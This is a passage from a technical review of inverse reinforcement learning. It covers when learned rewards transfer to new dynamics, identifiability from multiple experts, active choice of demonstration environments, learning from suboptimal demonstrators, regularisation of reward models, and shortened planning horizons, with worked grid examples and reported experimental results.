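rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P is the table of transition probabilities under the optimal policy and |S| the number of states. Roughly, this means that the policy ends up in the same part of the environment wherever it starts. They show that large random transition tables almost always meet this condition, and conclude that the method itself isn't to blame for poor transfer. However, the toll road is a counterexample to their theorem. The commuter's round trip meets the rank condition, but the false reward still fits.

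Their experiments are more convincing. They compared two training algorithms: PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, and SAC, which reuses old experience. Across three pairs of mazes and two altered robots, retraining with SAC on rewards learned with PPO produced good new policies, with results close to those for the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Whether a reward passes the test can therefore depend on the algorithm, so it is worth retraining with more than one.

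### How much the dynamics can change

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner whose dynamics differ from the expert's. The learner matches how often the expert visits each state, but in its own environment. They compare its policy with the one it would have learned from an expert in that same environment, and prove that the true returns differ by at most

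γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. To get d, add up the absolute differences between the two environments' transition probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total.

With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is 90d. If one action slips 1 percentage point more often in one environment than in the other, d is 0.02 and the bound is 1.8. Returns lie between −10 and 10, so the loss can never exceed 20, and the bound becomes useless once about 11 percentage points of probability have moved. Viano and colleagues show that the loss equals the bound in some environments, so no smaller bound of this form holds in general. An engineer can use the bound to work out how accurate a simulator has to be. To guarantee a loss below 1, the simulator's transition probabilities can be off by about half a percentage point.

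This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that a tiny error in the assumed dynamics can make the learned reward very wrong, because here the policy runs under the same dynamics that the learner used to infer the reward. The bound also assumes that the learner can visit each state as often as the expert does, which may be impossible for a robot with shorter legs than the expert's.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions for a frozen reward to transfer to new dynamics. In the paper, a reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if training on it loses at most ε under each of them. To transfer without loss to all possible dynamics, the reward must be correct up to a constant. Earlier work had shown that two maximum entropy experts with the same reward can identify it this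 precisely, provided their dynamics differ enough that no shaping except a constant leaves both experts' policies unchanged. That condition is again a yes-or-no test on the rank of a matrix.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing the rank test isn't enough when demonstrations are limited. In their example, an agent moves between a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In the first environment, its actions have no effect. In the second, one action in the bad state makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there. If the difference is 1 percentage point, the expert avoids that action 50.2% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would avoid it 49.8% of the time. The two environments pass the rank test, but telling the two experts apart takes more than 100,000 visits to the bad state. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the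 good state, a policy trained on the opposite reward stays with probability 0.36, compared with 0.66 for the true reward.

Principal angles can replace the rank test. They measure how close the shaping terms that leave the expert's behavior unchanged in one environment are to those that do so in the other. In this example the angle is nearly zero, so even a small error in the estimated policies can reverse the reward. If the angles are large and the learned reward explains both experts well enough, it is guaranteed to transfer to any dynamics with an error of at most a given ε. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the dynamics. An engineer who can choose the experts' environments should therefore pick ones that differ strongly.

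### Testing without a true reward

Outside of benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to score policies against. One substitute is to show people what the new policies achieve in a changed environment alongside what the expert or another policy achieves there, without saying which is which. The judges should be people who know what the designer wants, since a demonstrator who doesn't know that coins can be picked up won't notice when a policy fails to collect them. The choice of situation also matters, because judges who watch layout A will find nothing wrong.

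Engineers can also inspect the reward directly. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a network to predict the true reward on an expert's transitions in a gridworld, and mapped which parts of the image affected its output. The network had learned a different rule from the true reward, so its predictions were accurate in the original environment but wrong in a changed one. The researchers point out that the learned reward would lead an agent to an object that destroys the goal, earning a true return of 0.

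Shaping can make the reward for a single step misleading, so comparing whole routes with the same start and end is safer. In layout B, adding up the learned rewards along the straight path and along the detour shows, before training a policy, that the learned reward gives the coin no value.

A third option is a probabilistic bound on the loss. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute one for any policy from the demonstrations alone:

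1. Use Bayesian IRL to sample N rewards that plausibly explain the demonstrations, scaling the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1.
2. For each sampled reward, calculate how much the policy loses compared with the optimal policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and pick one slightly above the desired percentile, to allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss is an upper limit on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

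In 2017, Brown and Niekum tested this bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids. It averaged 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. An older bound based on feature counts was 143 with one demonstration and 48 with nine, although no loss in this task can exceed 20. Reducing that bound to 0.94 would have taken 23,146 demonstrations.

They also used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. The bounds were 0.85 for a safe policy, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them, which is the right order. A worst-case comparison of feature counts ranked the safe policy last, because that policy favored the right lane and the demonstrator had used all three lanes.

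The bound can cover a layout that no expert has demonstrated. Suppose only the coin's weight w is unknown, and every value from −2 to 10 seems equally likely after demonstrations in layout A. Walking straight in layout B loses w − 2 if w is above 2, so the 95th percentile of the loss is 7.4. If the upper limit were 6 instead of 10, that percentile would be 3.6. Only the lower limit of −2 comes from the demonstrations, and the rest of this distribution comes from the engineer's prior beliefs.

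The bound also depends on the behavioural model. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random but the demonstrator was modelled as almost perfect, the bound was often too low. With the demonstrator who doesn't know about the coin, the bound for layout B would be close to zero, although the true loss is 2.

### Rewards recovered from language-model demonstrations

Language models show how these substitutes work in practice. Developers often fine-tune a model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in example answers. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this training is equivalent to a form of IRL without discounting. The logarithm of the fine-tuned model's probability for each token is then a reward with shaping added.

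Using this reward directly causes a problem. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total, and the reward favours short answers. Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

A token gets a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model further on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts. Because no true reward was available, they had GPT-4o choose between the new model's answers and the fine-tuned model's. The first three columns below show how often the new model won on three sets of prompts, with ties counted as half. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

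| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32, 5.54 |

Without the subtraction, the win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, and all four MT-Bench scores were lower than before the extra training.

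These gains are good evidence that the reward contains something useful beyond the fine-tuned policy. But this is an easier test than retraining from scratch, because training used familiar prompts and started from a model that already imitated the expert. The answers were compared with the fine-tuned model's, so a win rate of 60% doesn't show how close they are to the expert's. And GPT-4o's preferences may differ from those of the people who will use the model.

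Li and colleagues also inspected the reward on a maths answer about overtime pay. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2, the reward for the wrong digit dropped, while most other tokens kept roughly the same reward. This is encouraging, but it is a single example they constructed themselves.

The training method again mattered a lot in one of their comparisons. When they gave Mistral the same total reward at the end of each answer instead of token by token, its win rates were between 46.6% and 49.8%, so someone who had tried only that version would probably have rejected the reward.

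They also prove that the true return rises by at least m − 2Hε, where m is the gain in learned return, H is the maximum number of tokens, and ε is the largest error in any token's reward. With 500 tokens and an ε of 0.05, the learned return would have to rise by more than 50 to guarantee that the true return improves. Nobody knows ε for a real language model, so the evidence for these rewards comes from the win rates.

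## Collecting demonstrations that narrow the possible rewards

If a learned reward fails in a new layout, one demonstration in that layout may be enough to fix it. In the coin grid, demonstrations in layout A fit every coin weight above −2. If an optimal expert then demonstrates fetching the coin in layout B, the lower limit rises to 2, and any weight above 2 is enough to make a policy fetch the coin there. Even a thousand more demonstrations in layout A would leave the limit at −2, because an optimal expert takes the same path every time.

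Demonstrations from a noisy expert do add information in layout A, but slowly. Suppose a maximum entropy expert with α = 1 chooses between two plans in each layout. In layout A, the straight path earns 6 and the way round the coin earns 0, so the expert picks the straight path with probability p = 0.998. In layout B, the expert fetches the coin with probability p = 0.88. The statistical information about w in one such choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.0025 in layout A and 0.105 in layout B. One demonstration in layout B therefore gives as much information about w as about 43 demonstrations in layout A.

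### When two environments are enough

Identifying a whole reward is harder than bounding one weight, but for maximum entropy experts two environments can be enough. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that a reward over n states and k actions consists of nk numbers, while the expert's policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, the potential Φ of a shaping term.

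A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount factor adds n unknowns, for a total of 2n. The rewards inferred from the two experts must agree for every state and action, which gives nk equations. If enough of these equations are independent, they determine the reward up to a constant.

The two environments are not different enough if some change to the reward, other than adding a constant, leaves the expert's behavior the same in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this failure in terms of shaping, where one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one.

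A false reward that adds a bonus at home and a penalty at both booths leaves the toll-road commuter's behaviour unchanged. Demonstrations from a second commuter with a different discount factor wouldn't rule out this reward, because it still affects both routes equally. Demonstrations from a commuter who can also take the bypass would, because the false reward predicts far too many trips on the bypass.

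Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate whether this condition holds. For each action a, the matrices I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ are placed side by side, where P¹ₐ and P²ₐ are the transition tables in the two environments, and the results for all actions are stacked. The experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, as required. On a 10 × 10 grid, changing the probability of a random move from 20% to 40% was enough to identify the reward up to a constant, as was changing only the discount factor.

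If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, a bonus for sunny days doesn't affect anyone's behaviour in any environment, so no number of experts can reveal it. The bonus also can't mislead a new policy that has no influence on the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition than determining the reward fully: rewards learned from two experts work in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. In their grid with wind, experts under four wind distributions left the reward undetermined, but a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal under a new wind distribution.

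Restricting the reward to known features also helps to identify it. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward. Once Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to three known features (output, existing capital and new investment), two experts were enough to identify it exactly, including the constant.

All of this assumes that the experts' policies are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that when the policies are estimated, the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data don't become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles for the same purpose. The two-environment result also doesn't cover optimal experts, whose policies give only inequality constraints on the reward. Amin and colleagues showed earlier that, for optimal experts, suitably chosen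 environments identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant.

### Choosing where the current reward is weakest

Engineers can often change an environment more cheaply than they can pay an expert, for example by moving an obstacle. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each new environment as follows:

1. Use Bayesian IRL to sample rewards that fit the demonstrations so far.
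2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest average regret over these rewards.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest average is highest.

We can try this on the coin grid by adding a layout C with the coin at (2, 2), where the agent can't fetch it and still reach the exit in time. Fetching the coin earns w − 6, and the straight path earns 2. We assume that after demonstrations in layout A, every w from −2 to 10 seems equally likely.

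| Layout | Lowest average regret after A | After A and B | After A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 |

The method collects a demonstration in layout B and then one in layout C, where the expert ignores the coin, which shows that w is at most 8. It then stops, although w could still be anywhere between 2 and 8, because a policy trained on the average of the remaining rewards is optimal in all three layouts. A method that chose demonstrations only to reduce uncertainty about w would keep collecting them even though they wouldn't change the policy.

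In the paper's maze experiment, the expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, while two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes revealed all three goals.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested simulated robots with altered bodies or gravity, and a continuous maze with added walls. Each method received 50 demonstrations. For the IRL methods, the researchers trained new policies on the final reward. The table shows scores in ten unseen environments per task, normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

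| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments worked better than using one on nearly every task, but choosing them carefully clearly helped only in the maze and on Swimmer. On Swimmer, behavioral cloning beat every IRL method, so an engineer should check whether a cloned policy already transfers before trying a more complex method. The selection method is also slow, because the number of policies it trains grows with the square of the number of rounds.

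### Choosing by information gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues offered no guarantee on how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues prove one for a different selection rule in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume a finite list of environments, a reward that is linear in known features, and a maximum entropy expert with a known temperature. The method works like this:

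1. *Cycle.* Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until the estimate is good enough to guide the choice.
2. *Estimate.* Fit one set of weights to all the demonstrations, using from each environment only the directions that it can identify.
3. *Measure.* For each environment, calculate an information matrix H, which shows how strongly the expert's behaviour there depends on each combination of weights. Add up the matrices of all demonstrations collected so far. An environment's information gain is large if its own H is large in a direction where this total is small.
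4. *Query.* Ask for a demonstration in the environment with the largest gain, then return to step 2.

With a single unknown weight and two plans that differ by one coin, H is the p(1 − p) from the start of this section, so the method would choose layout B. With several weights, the choice also depends on the running total. After many demonstrations in layout B, the coin's weight is well known, so a layout that reveals something about the exit has the larger gain.

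After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in any environment P is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g(P) B²

Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the listed environments can identify together, d⋆ is a similar number that also allows for noise in the demonstrations, and B is the largest possible length of the weight vector. g(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on directions that none of the listed environments reveal.

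The first term halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. It doesn't depend on the number of environments on the list, but the corresponding bound for taking turns does. The second term is zero for every environment on the list. More demonstrations don't reduce it for other environments, so an engineer has to add different environments to the list or train a policy that hedges over the remaining rewards.

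If the expert acts on a reward slightly different from the true one, the bound gains a third term, the expert's own regret. More data can't remove this term either.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 mazes, about a third of them unsolvable, and measured the worst loss across each set. Without the initial cycle, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. The full method, which spent a third of its budget on the cycle, reached it after about 60. The method includes the cycle for the sake of the proof, and in these experiments the cycle only increased the number of demonstrations needed.

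The rule often picked unsolvable mazes. When every goal is blocked, a maximum entropy expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. A person in a blocked maze might give up instead, so this inference depends heavily on the model of the expert.

In another test, each method learned from 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments with 20 states. The active methods could choose from ten such environments. In some sets, the environments differed from one another by about the same amount, while in others a few differed greatly from the rest. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and including the entropy bonus.

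| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active selection after the cycle | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Rewards learned in one environment did worse than behaviour cloning in both columns, although transfer is supposed to be the advantage of IRL. A likely reason is that the new policies optimised parts of the reward that the demonstrations had left undetermined. Choosing environments carefully made little difference when all of them were about equally informative, but it cut the loss by about a third when some were more informative than others.

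Choosing all the environments before seeing any of the expert's answers worked nearly as well as taking turns with the expert in this test, but worse in the mazes. Villin and colleagues tested only small environments where they could compute the policies directly, and they leave neural network rewards to future work.

### Learning from demonstrators who are not optimal

An engineer who can't change the environment may still be able to find more demonstrators, including bad ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the engineer for an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret, then keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

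Suppose two people demonstrate in layout B. Anna walks straight to the exit and earns 2. Ben always fetches the coin but reaches the exit in time on only half his attempts, so he averages 1. The best possible return is 4, which makes their true regrets 2 and 3. If the engineer states exactly these limits:

- Anna's regret is w − 2 when w is above 2, so w is at most 4.
- Ben's regret is 3 when w is at least 2, and 5 − w when it is lower, so w is at least 2.

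Neither of them is a good demonstrator, yet every weight strictly between these limits produces a policy that fetches the coin.

The result depends on the stated limits. Raising Ben's limit to 4 allows weights as low as 1, some of which fail in layout B. Lowering his limit to 2 leaves no possible weight, which alerts the engineer to the mistake. Lowering Anna's limit to 1 is more dangerous, because it excludes the true weight of 4 without warning. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

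The method provably works if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. It also works without any near-optimal demonstrator if every badly wrong reward would put at least one demonstrator's regret above its limit. A constant reward still meets every limit, because no demonstrator has any regret under it. To avoid such rewards, the method picks the reward within the limits under which the average demonstrator outperforms a deliberately poor baseline policy by the most.

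The main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. With the new method, the optimal policy's regret under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. It fell only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum entropy method that pooled all the demonstrations. When the demonstrators instead became steadily better, up to one who knew every portal, regret reached 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with the maximum entropy method.

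These figures are less conclusive than they look because they measure how the optimal policy scores under the learned reward, and a constant reward would get a perfect 0. Training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its return under the true reward would be a stronger test.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant score would get, because it rewarded the mistakes that most of the demonstrators shared.

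### Asking about a neglected feature

People can also leave part of the reward unclear because they were concentrating on something else. Somebody who guides a robot arm with a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at all sorts of distances. The program can't tell whether this person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot ask:

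1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to the feature, and find the set of features that the person most probably neglected.
3. Name those features in plain language and ask for demonstrations that take them into account.
4. Fit one reward to all the demonstrations, giving each feature more weight in the demonstrations where the person was attending to it.

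In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five targeted ones, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot either named the neglected feature, showed its current behaviour or gave no guidance. Naming the feature raised the learned reward's score by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories. Showing the behaviour lowered it by 0.016, and giving no guidance lowered it by 0.018.

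Most of this small gain depended on the weighting in step 4. Without it, demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the score by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation still matters because it justifies the weighting. People who were told to think about the laptop became less careful about other features, and a program that treated all demonstrations alike could wrongly infer that those features didn't matter to them.

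The participants didn't find the explanations less work, and only five of the twelve preferred them. The robot in the user study always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether step 2 works with real people.

The method requires a list of candidate features that includes the neglected one, and assumes that people attend to the features the robot names. It also needs an environment where attending to a feature visibly changes the demonstrations. In layout A, the expert picks up the coin on every trip whether or not it values coins, so the variation is zero either way and the robot has no reason to ask.

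## Constraining the reward while it is being learned

Engineers who can't collect better demonstrations can still limit which rewards the program may return. A neural network can fit a few dozen recorded walks by memorising them, including one person's detour around a puddle. Memorising is harder if the network's output can't change sharply from one place to the next, or if the reward has to explain several people's walks equally well.

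A constraint like this helps only if the true reward satisfies it, at least roughly. Demonstrations in layout A of the coin grid are consistent with a coin weight of 0, so penalizing large weights sets the weight to 0, and the resulting policy walks past the coin in layout B. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state has the same drawback when the true reward depends on actions.

### Smoothness penalties

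Most of the evidence on smooth rewards comes from adversarial imitation, where a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's and its output serves as the reward. If the classifier separates the two perfectly, the reward can be high on the expert's exact movements and low everywhere else, so a nearly correct step may get no more reward than a fall. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk, then paused the policy's training and retrained the classifier, which very quickly learned to separate the policy's movements from the expert's perfectly.

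A gradient penalty discourages these spikes. It adds a term to the classifier's training loss:

λ E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

∇D is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the state and action, so its length measures how steeply the output changes. The target steepness is k, often 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The original version averages over random points on the straight lines between the expert's data and the policy's.

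Spectral normalisation limits steepness through the network's weights instead. It rescales each layer's weight matrix to make its largest singular value 1, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the functions between the layers don't increase distances either, the network's output never changes faster than its input.

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) tested gradient penalties and spectral normalisation on six simulated robots with ten demonstrations each. The training algorithm was off-policy, meaning that it reused old experience. Without a gradient penalty, the policies earned almost nothing. Spectral normalisation alone helped only slightly, while the gradient penalty brought the policies close to the expert. A one-sided version, which penalises only gradients longer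 than k, worked about as well, so the upper limit seems to be the important part.

The penalty mattered much less for an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience. On most robots, that algorithm reached its best performance without the penalty, and on two of them it did so sooner than with it. Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to how off-policy methods estimate long-term value. These methods train the estimate partly on its own predictions, so a spike in the reward becomes a spike in the estimated value, which the policy is then trained to pursue.

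A larger study a year later weakened the case for preferring the gradient penalty. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks and compared seven ways of regularising the classifier. Spectral normalisation did best overall, but two standard techniques often did as well: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks its weights. The easier robots needed no explicit regularisation. They also found that the type of regularisation interacts strongly with the classifier's learning rate, so tests that vary only one of them can mislead.

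More recent results are also mixed. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) used spectral normalisation without a gradient penalty, though every off-policy adversarial method it was compared with needed one. Its reward model differs from theirs because it uses a second network that stays fixed after random initialisation. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation appeared to stabilise training, but didn't test this rigorously.

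One can also penalise the size of the reward instead of its slope. The gradient in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) corresponds to choosing the reward r that minimises

E_policy[r] − E_expert[r] + (α/2) · ((1 − ω) E_policy[r²] + ω E_expert[r²])

where α is the strength of the penalty and ω divides it between the two sets of data. With α = 1 and ω = 0.5, an action that only the expert takes gets a reward of 2, one that only the policy takes gets −2, and one that both take equally often gets 0. Without the penalty, the first two rewards would grow until they reached whatever limit the program imposed. The paper uses the penalty to derive a bound on the reward error.

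Smoothness is a poor assumption when the true reward changes abruptly between neighbouring states. Suppose the reward in the coin grid may change by at most 1 between neighbouring cells. If the cells around the coin keep their true rewards, the coin's reward can be at most 1, and the learner walks past the coin in layout B. Raising the rewards of the surrounding cells would allow a larger reward for the coin, but the learner would then be rewarded just for being near it.

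Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train simulated drivers in *DecompGAIL*. They note that regularisation of this kind makes the classifier less expressive. In traffic, a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision, and a smooth reward has to score the two almost alike. They constrain the reward's inputs instead. A standard classifier may give a careful driver a low reward because two other cars nearby have crashed, which rarely happens in the expert data. Their classifier scores each car only on how it relates to the road and to one neighbour at a time, so crashes between other cars can't affect the score. Training was more stable and the simulated traffic more realistic than with the standard classifier.

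### Rewards that hold across groups of demonstrators

When demonstrations from different people are pooled, IRL can mistake a common habit for a difference in reward. Suppose 40 people reach a goal by an upper path and 10 by a lower one, though both paths are equally good. Maximum entropy IRL with α = 1 assigns the upper path 1.39 more reward than the lower one, as it did for the commuter's bridge and tunnel. If an obstacle later lengthens the upper path, a policy trained on this reward may still take it when the lower path is better.

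Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep the groups separate. They assume that all the demonstrators pursue the same goal and that the differences between groups reflect personal preferences, which the reward should leave out. Their method looks for a reward that suits every group at once. Let L_e(r) be the negative log-likelihood of group e's demonstrations under the reward r. In its simplest form, the method minimises

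Σ_e [ L_e(r) + λ (dL_e(w·r)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The number w scales the reward up or down. If the derivative is zero for every group, no group's behaviour would fit better with a larger or smaller scale. For maximum entropy IRL, the derivative is the difference between the average learned return of the model's trajectories and that of group e's demonstrations. A zero penalty therefore requires every group to have the same average learned return, so in the example the two paths must have equal learned returns. A reward of zero everywhere also has no penalty, so the likelihood term is needed to keep the reward informative.

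Ovinnikov and colleagues first compared rewards on small gridworlds. In one, three groups of very different sizes took different paths from the bottom left corner to the top right. Plain maximum entropy IRL overfitted to the observed paths, and a penalty on large weights didn't prevent this. The invariance penalty gave a reward that accounted for all three paths, and strengthening the penalty improved the reward.

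In another gridworld, five groups of equal size crossed from one side to the other. Plain maximum entropy IRL again rewarded the observed paths. Spectral normalisation gave a simpler reward but lost the horizontal slope towards the goal, which the invariance penalty recovered. The researchers judged these rewards from maps of them rather than by training policies and measuring their returns.

The experiments used five simulated robots. Each reward was learned with an adversarial method and then frozen, and new policies were trained on it after the robot's physics had been changed. The table gives the new policies' true return divided by the expert's, for rewards learned with adversarial IRL and random changes to body mass.

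| Robot | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Walker2d | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| Hopper | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Humanoid | 0.93 | 0.37 | 1.07 |

Both penalties usually made the reward much more useful for retraining. The invariance penalty barely changed results while the original policy was training alongside the reward, so its benefit would have been easy to miss without retraining. The invariance penalty's advantage over the gradient penalty is less certain, because the difference is large compared with the variation between runs only on Humanoid, where the gradient penalty did real harm.

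The comparison also favours the invariance penalty, because the researchers tried four strengths for it but only two for the smoothness penalty, then chose the best strengths for each robot. An engineer without the true reward couldn't choose strengths this way. The ratios above 1 are weaker evidence than they look. The paper lists the same expert score for all four kinds of physical change, so that score doesn't measure how well an expert could do on each altered robot. With two other adversarial methods, the invariance penalty again had the highest average on every robot after the change in body mass, but the ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.85.

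The demonstrators in the robot tests differed mainly because the researchers added random noise to their actions, but real people may disagree about something that matters. Suppose one group in layout B fetches the coin, while another doesn't know that it can. A strong invariance penalty pushes the coin's weight towards 2, which makes the two routes equally valuable. If the designer values the coin at 4, the penalty has removed the preference that the reward should have captured. If nobody knows about the coin, the groups agree, so the penalty can't reveal the mistake.

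### A shorter planning horizon

An engineer can also constrain the reward indirectly by assuming that the expert looks less far ahead than it really does. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.1% with a factor of 0.5. One misplaced reward can therefore change the best action across much of a small grid at 0.99, but affects little beyond the nearby cells at 0.5.

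Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this as the number of policies that can be optimal. They fix which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. With a discount factor of 0, the agent always takes that action, so only one policy can be optimal. As the discount factor rises, later rewards can outweigh immediate ones, and more policies can be optimal. In one environment they construct, with 100 states and nine actions, over 10⁹¹ policies could be optimal as the discount factor approaches 1. A few demonstrations can easily fit the wrong one. The count depends on fixing the best immediate actions. If the reward can favour any action in any state, every policy is optimal for some reward even at a discount factor of 0.

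Shortening the horizon has a cost, because the policy then undervalues distant rewards. If γ₀ is the true discount factor and γ̂ the shorter one, Xu and colleagues limit this part of the loss to

(γ₀ − γ̂) R_max / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

where R_max is the largest reward. The cost falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀, while the risk of overfitting rises, so the best value may lie in between. The formula is too loose for choosing that value. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 90 R_max when no return can exceed 100 R_max. Their bound on the other part of the loss, from learning the reward with limited data, has a gap in its proof. The theorem has this error shrinking as data are added, but the appendix derives a limit that grows with the square root of the number of samples. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

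They tested the idea on four kinds of environment, with ten random examples of each. Two were gridworlds with a reward of 1 at each goal, one a 10 × 10 grid with four goals and the other a 15 × 15 grid with six. The other two were "Objectworlds", 10 × 10 grids with coloured objects. The reward depended on the colour of the object in a cell in one, and on how close the cell was to objects of two colours in the other. The true discount factor was 0.99. They ran a version of Ng and Russell's linear programming method from 2000 with many discount factors, and counted the states where the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert.

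The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four environments, whatever the amount of data. When data were limited, the number of wrong actions generally fell as the discount factor rose, then climbed steeply. The best value was high when demonstrations were very scarce, because looking further ahead let the program predict actions in states nobody had demonstrated. With more data, it dropped as overfitting became the main problem, then rose again once there were enough data to prevent overfitting.

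Maximum entropy IRL showed the same pattern when the number of steps it planned ahead was varied, with a true horizon of 20. That test isolates the effect of the horizon less well, because each horizon used a new set of demonstrations with the same total number of steps. Shorter horizons therefore came with more demonstrations from more starting points, which may explain part of their advantage.

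Wrong actions are also an imperfect measure of loss, as Ratia and colleagues' sailing problem showed.

### How a wrong discount factor can help

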